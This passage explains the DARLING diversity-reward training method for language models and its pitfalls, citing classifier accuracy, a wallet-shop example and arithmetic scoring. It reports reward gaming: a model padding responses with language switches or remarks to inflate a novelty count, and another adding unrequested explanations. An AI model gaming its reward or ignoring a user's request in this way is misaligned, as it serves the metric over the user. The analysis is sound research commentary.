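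Novelty and diversity can therefore move in opposite directions, although the differences here are small. The percentages imply about 435 comparisons, so chance could explain gaps of four or five points. The judges are also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with the citation model 77% of the time and with GPT-5.1 on originality 72% of the time. Predicted citations are also a doubtful measure of an unusual idea's worth, because a model trained on past citations may give too low a score to work unlike anything in its data.

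### Empty differences and wrong answers

A model can earn a reward for diversity without producing more ideas. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word phrases that no other response contained, the model inflated the count on mathematics problems by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO. On chat prompts, the same reward gave good quality scores but only 3.59 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

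A classifier that compares meanings makes this harder, but it also makes mistakes. DARLING's classifier agreed with human annotators on 78% of pairs from chat. If its errors are equally common in both directions, then in a group of eight responses that all use a river metaphor, it would judge each response to be different from one or two of the others. Training would then favour whichever responses the classifier misjudged. The mathematics classifier reached 89%, but on labels from another language model, which may have made systematic mistakes about when two solutions use the same method.

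Training can reward a difference the user did not want, even when the answers are correctly classified as different. In one example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for the first shop to try for a leather wallet and wants one suggestion with no explanation. The original Llama 3.3 answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and added a paragraph of reasons each time. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, but the user had asked for no reasons, so part of this variety came from ignoring the request.

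Differences in style can also be mistaken for differences in content. Albalak and colleagues compared how often responses used common words such as "the" and "of", which reflect style more than content. By this measure, DARLING's responses were about three times as far from the original model's style as those written with primers. On the time-traveller prompt, DARLING produced a bulleted report, while a simpler method that rewarded distance between embeddings produced a single terse sentence. Both differ from ordinary prose, but they might not contain many new ideas.

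The most serious risk arises when a question has one right answer and the reward is only approximate. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times, with seven answers of 408 and one of 398. A reward model might score the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. Under DARLING, each 408 differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward falls to 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.13. The 398 differs from all seven and keeps its 0.3, so training favours the mistake. This can't happen when a checker gives wrong answers zero, which helps to explain why DARLING improved accuracy in mathematics. After training with a reward model, it did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on Arena-Hard's general hard prompts (31.1% against 33.9%), though the margins of error overlap.

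Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding variety only on open-ended prompts. Albalak and colleagues had a language model rate prompts for open-endedness, complexity and creative potential, then trained only on the 21,075 with high combined scores. A company training a general-purpose model would have to sort its prompts similarly, and still check that the model didn't start varying its answers to factual questions.

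Published experiments provide little evidence of how widely commercial products use such methods. Meta's researchers applied DARLING to Llama models that the company had already released, but this doesn't show that Meta trains its own chatbots this way. In a 2025 talk on ChatGPT's post-training, Barret Zoph and John Schulman, who had both worked on it at OpenAI, described preserving diversity and interestingness as an open problem, according to Li, Chen and colleagues.
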